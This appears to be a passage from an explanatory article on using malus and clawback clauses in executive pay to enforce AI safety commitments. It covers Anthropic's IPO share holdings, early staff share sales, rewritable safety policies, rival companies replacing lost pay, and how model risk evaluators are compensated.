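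The best combination is probably automatic penalties for missed deadlines and for breaking a few specific rules, plus a larger penalty after serious harm. The board could reduce the larger penalty if the company found and reported the problem itself. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones. Such a log would give a board the dates it needs and make it harder for an executive to claim that nobody told her.

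### Founders' shares and early sales

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October, and its prospectus shows that a malus clause could take little from a founder. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, held 1,717,000 unvested share awards at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). They could not vest until the listing took effect, so the board could have cancelled all of them in July if his contract allowed it. But Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that he also owned about 240.6 million shares. The unvested awards equalled 0.7% of that holding.

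If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, as some investors expected, his shares are worth nearly $24 billion and the unvested awards about $170 million. A release that raised the share price by 1% would gain him more than he would lose, even if malus were certain to cancel all the unvested awards. The executive with $500 million of shares in the earlier example faced the same problem on a smaller scale.

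This comparison is complicated by a pledge from each of Anthropic's seven founders to give 80% of their shares to charity. If Amodei cares only about the money he keeps, the 1% rise is worth about $47 million to him, and malus would deter him if he thought he had more than a 28% chance of losing the awards. But someone who gives away billions presumably cares what the money does, so the pledge may not change his incentives much.

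A hired executive could lose a much larger share of her wealth. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, joined in 2024 with options on 14 million shares, and more than half were still unvested at the end of 2025. Rao doesn't run model testing, but a head of safety hired on similar terms could lose most of her wealth through malus.

Executives can escape both malus and a fall in the share price by selling early. A private company's shares don't trade on an exchange, so the company occasionally organises a sale, often by buying the shares itself. In 2025 Anthropic let staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their holdings, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that a larger sale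 in April 2026 paid shareholders about $4.66 billion.

The April sale was in the same month as the earliest breach, about three months before Anthropic discovered it. Sellers didn't benefit from the delay, since investors later expected to pay several times the April price. But that increase also shows that the incidents didn't hurt the share price enough to punish anyone. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion in October, after the company had disclosed the breaches. Growing revenue and demand for AI shares could easily have hidden a loss from the incidents.

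A private company that runs a share sale can set the conditions. It could hold back a fifth of each executive's proceeds for five years and keep the money if a serious violation came to light. If an executive sold $50 million of shares, the board could withhold $10 million without suing her. This becomes harder once the shares trade on an exchange. Anthropic's plan would let eligible holders transfer 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results, so the best time to add such a condition is before the listing.

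Staff might resist a safety clawback, especially at OpenAI, where an old exit provision threatened critics' vested shares. The Hindu's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman apologises for employee exit conditions* quotes Altman as saying he was "genuinely embarrassed" by the provision. A safety clause should therefore apply only to senior executives and state that criticising the company can never trigger it.

Founders can also block a clawback clause. Anthropic planned to give its founders 50.1% of the votes on shareholder proposals, so outside investors couldn't force the company to adopt one. The trust could appoint directors who would adopt one, but the blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

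### Harm that appears years later

All three incidents came to light within about three months, when most of that year's pay could still be withheld. Others may take longer to come to light. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it could still find breaches more than a year old.

Harm from a released model can appear much later than harm from a test. For example, someone might find a way around a 2026 model's safeguards in 2031 and use it to design a weapon. Amodei's unvested awards were due to vest in quarterly instalments from February 2026. If the 12 instalments are equal, the last will vest in November 2028, leaving nothing to cancel by 2031. Even the four-year minimum for British bankers would be too short.

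A longer deferral would help, but by 2031 the executive could reasonably say that nobody in 2026 had known how to test for the danger. The board would have to judge her by what was known at the time, and the TEPCO case shows that two courts can reach very different conclusions about that. It would be fairer to penalise her for skipping a test that the company had promised to run. That would also be easier to prove, and someone could discover it from the records within a year or two.

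### Safety rules the company can rewrite

A company can weaken a clawback clause tied to its published safety rules by changing those rules. In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, although it hadn't defined the fourth level in the detail it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

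Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old promise, and that its current policy set out which capabilities would require the fourth level. On that view, it broke no rule. An executive whose pay depended on following "the company's safety policy" would have lost nothing, although the company hadn't done what it promised in 2023.

A board could let the company weaken a rule in its safety policy only with the approval of directors who hold no shares, and could delay the change's effect on pay for six months. The company could still tighten a rule at any time. This would be better than tying each year's share award to the version of the policy in force when the board granted it, because AI changes quickly and an executive might have to spend money on an obsolete test to protect her pay.

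### Rivals ready to hire

Malus deters an executive only if nobody else replaces the pay she loses. Employees who resign usually lose their unvested shares, so a company recruiting a senior person often offers new shares to make up for the loss. If an executive expects her board to cancel $8 million and a rival offers her $8 million to join, the penalty costs her nothing.

AI companies compete hard for experienced people, and some leave to start rivals. Heidecke's predecessor at OpenAI, Lilian Weng, left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab. Her move shows how many options a senior safety specialist has, though there is no suggestion that she was avoiding a penalty.

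From 2017, British regulators addressed this problem in banking by requiring any bank that replaced a recruit's lost bonus to allow the replacement to be reduced if the old employer later found misconduct. AI companies would probably need a law to do the same, because none of them has a reason to go first, and an agreement among rivals about how to treat each other's staff could break competition law. Publishing the finding against an executive would be simpler and might make rivals less willing to hire her.

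### Pay for the people who assess risk

Even strong penalties in executives' contracts won't help much if the staff who test the models have a financial reason to approve them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes grading AI companies' safety frameworks from A to F on several criteria, including how likely staff are to comply. Financial consequences for non-compliance count in a company's favour. A public grade could embarrass a company into adopting a penalty clause, though a company could also try to improve its grade with a trivial one. Graders should therefore check how large the penalty is and whether anyone has ever had to pay it.

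One proposal on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, is to pay risk evaluators in cash instead of shares. Suppose an evaluator owns $3 million of shares and discovers a problem that would delay a release and cut the share price by 2%. Reporting it would cost her $60,000. That might not make her lie, but it could influence how she interprets an ambiguous result.

The main drawback is the cost. In June 2025 Anthropic granted options with an exercise price of $2.38 a share, and by the end of the year it valued the shares at $17.66 each. An evaluator who took $500,000 in cash instead of shares at the June price would have missed out on a gain of about $3.2 million. Few people would accept that unless the company paid them far more in cash than their colleagues received in shares.

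The two proposals conflict if a company applies both to the same person, because an evaluator who could lose her pay for missing a danger has a reason to defend her original verdict when new evidence appears. It makes more sense to put penalties on the executives who approve releases and to pay evaluators in cash that they forfeit only if they falsify or hide results. But cash doesn't protect an evaluator from being fired. If the three former OpenAI employees are right about why they lost their jobs, evaluators also need a rule that management can't fire them without independent directors' approval.
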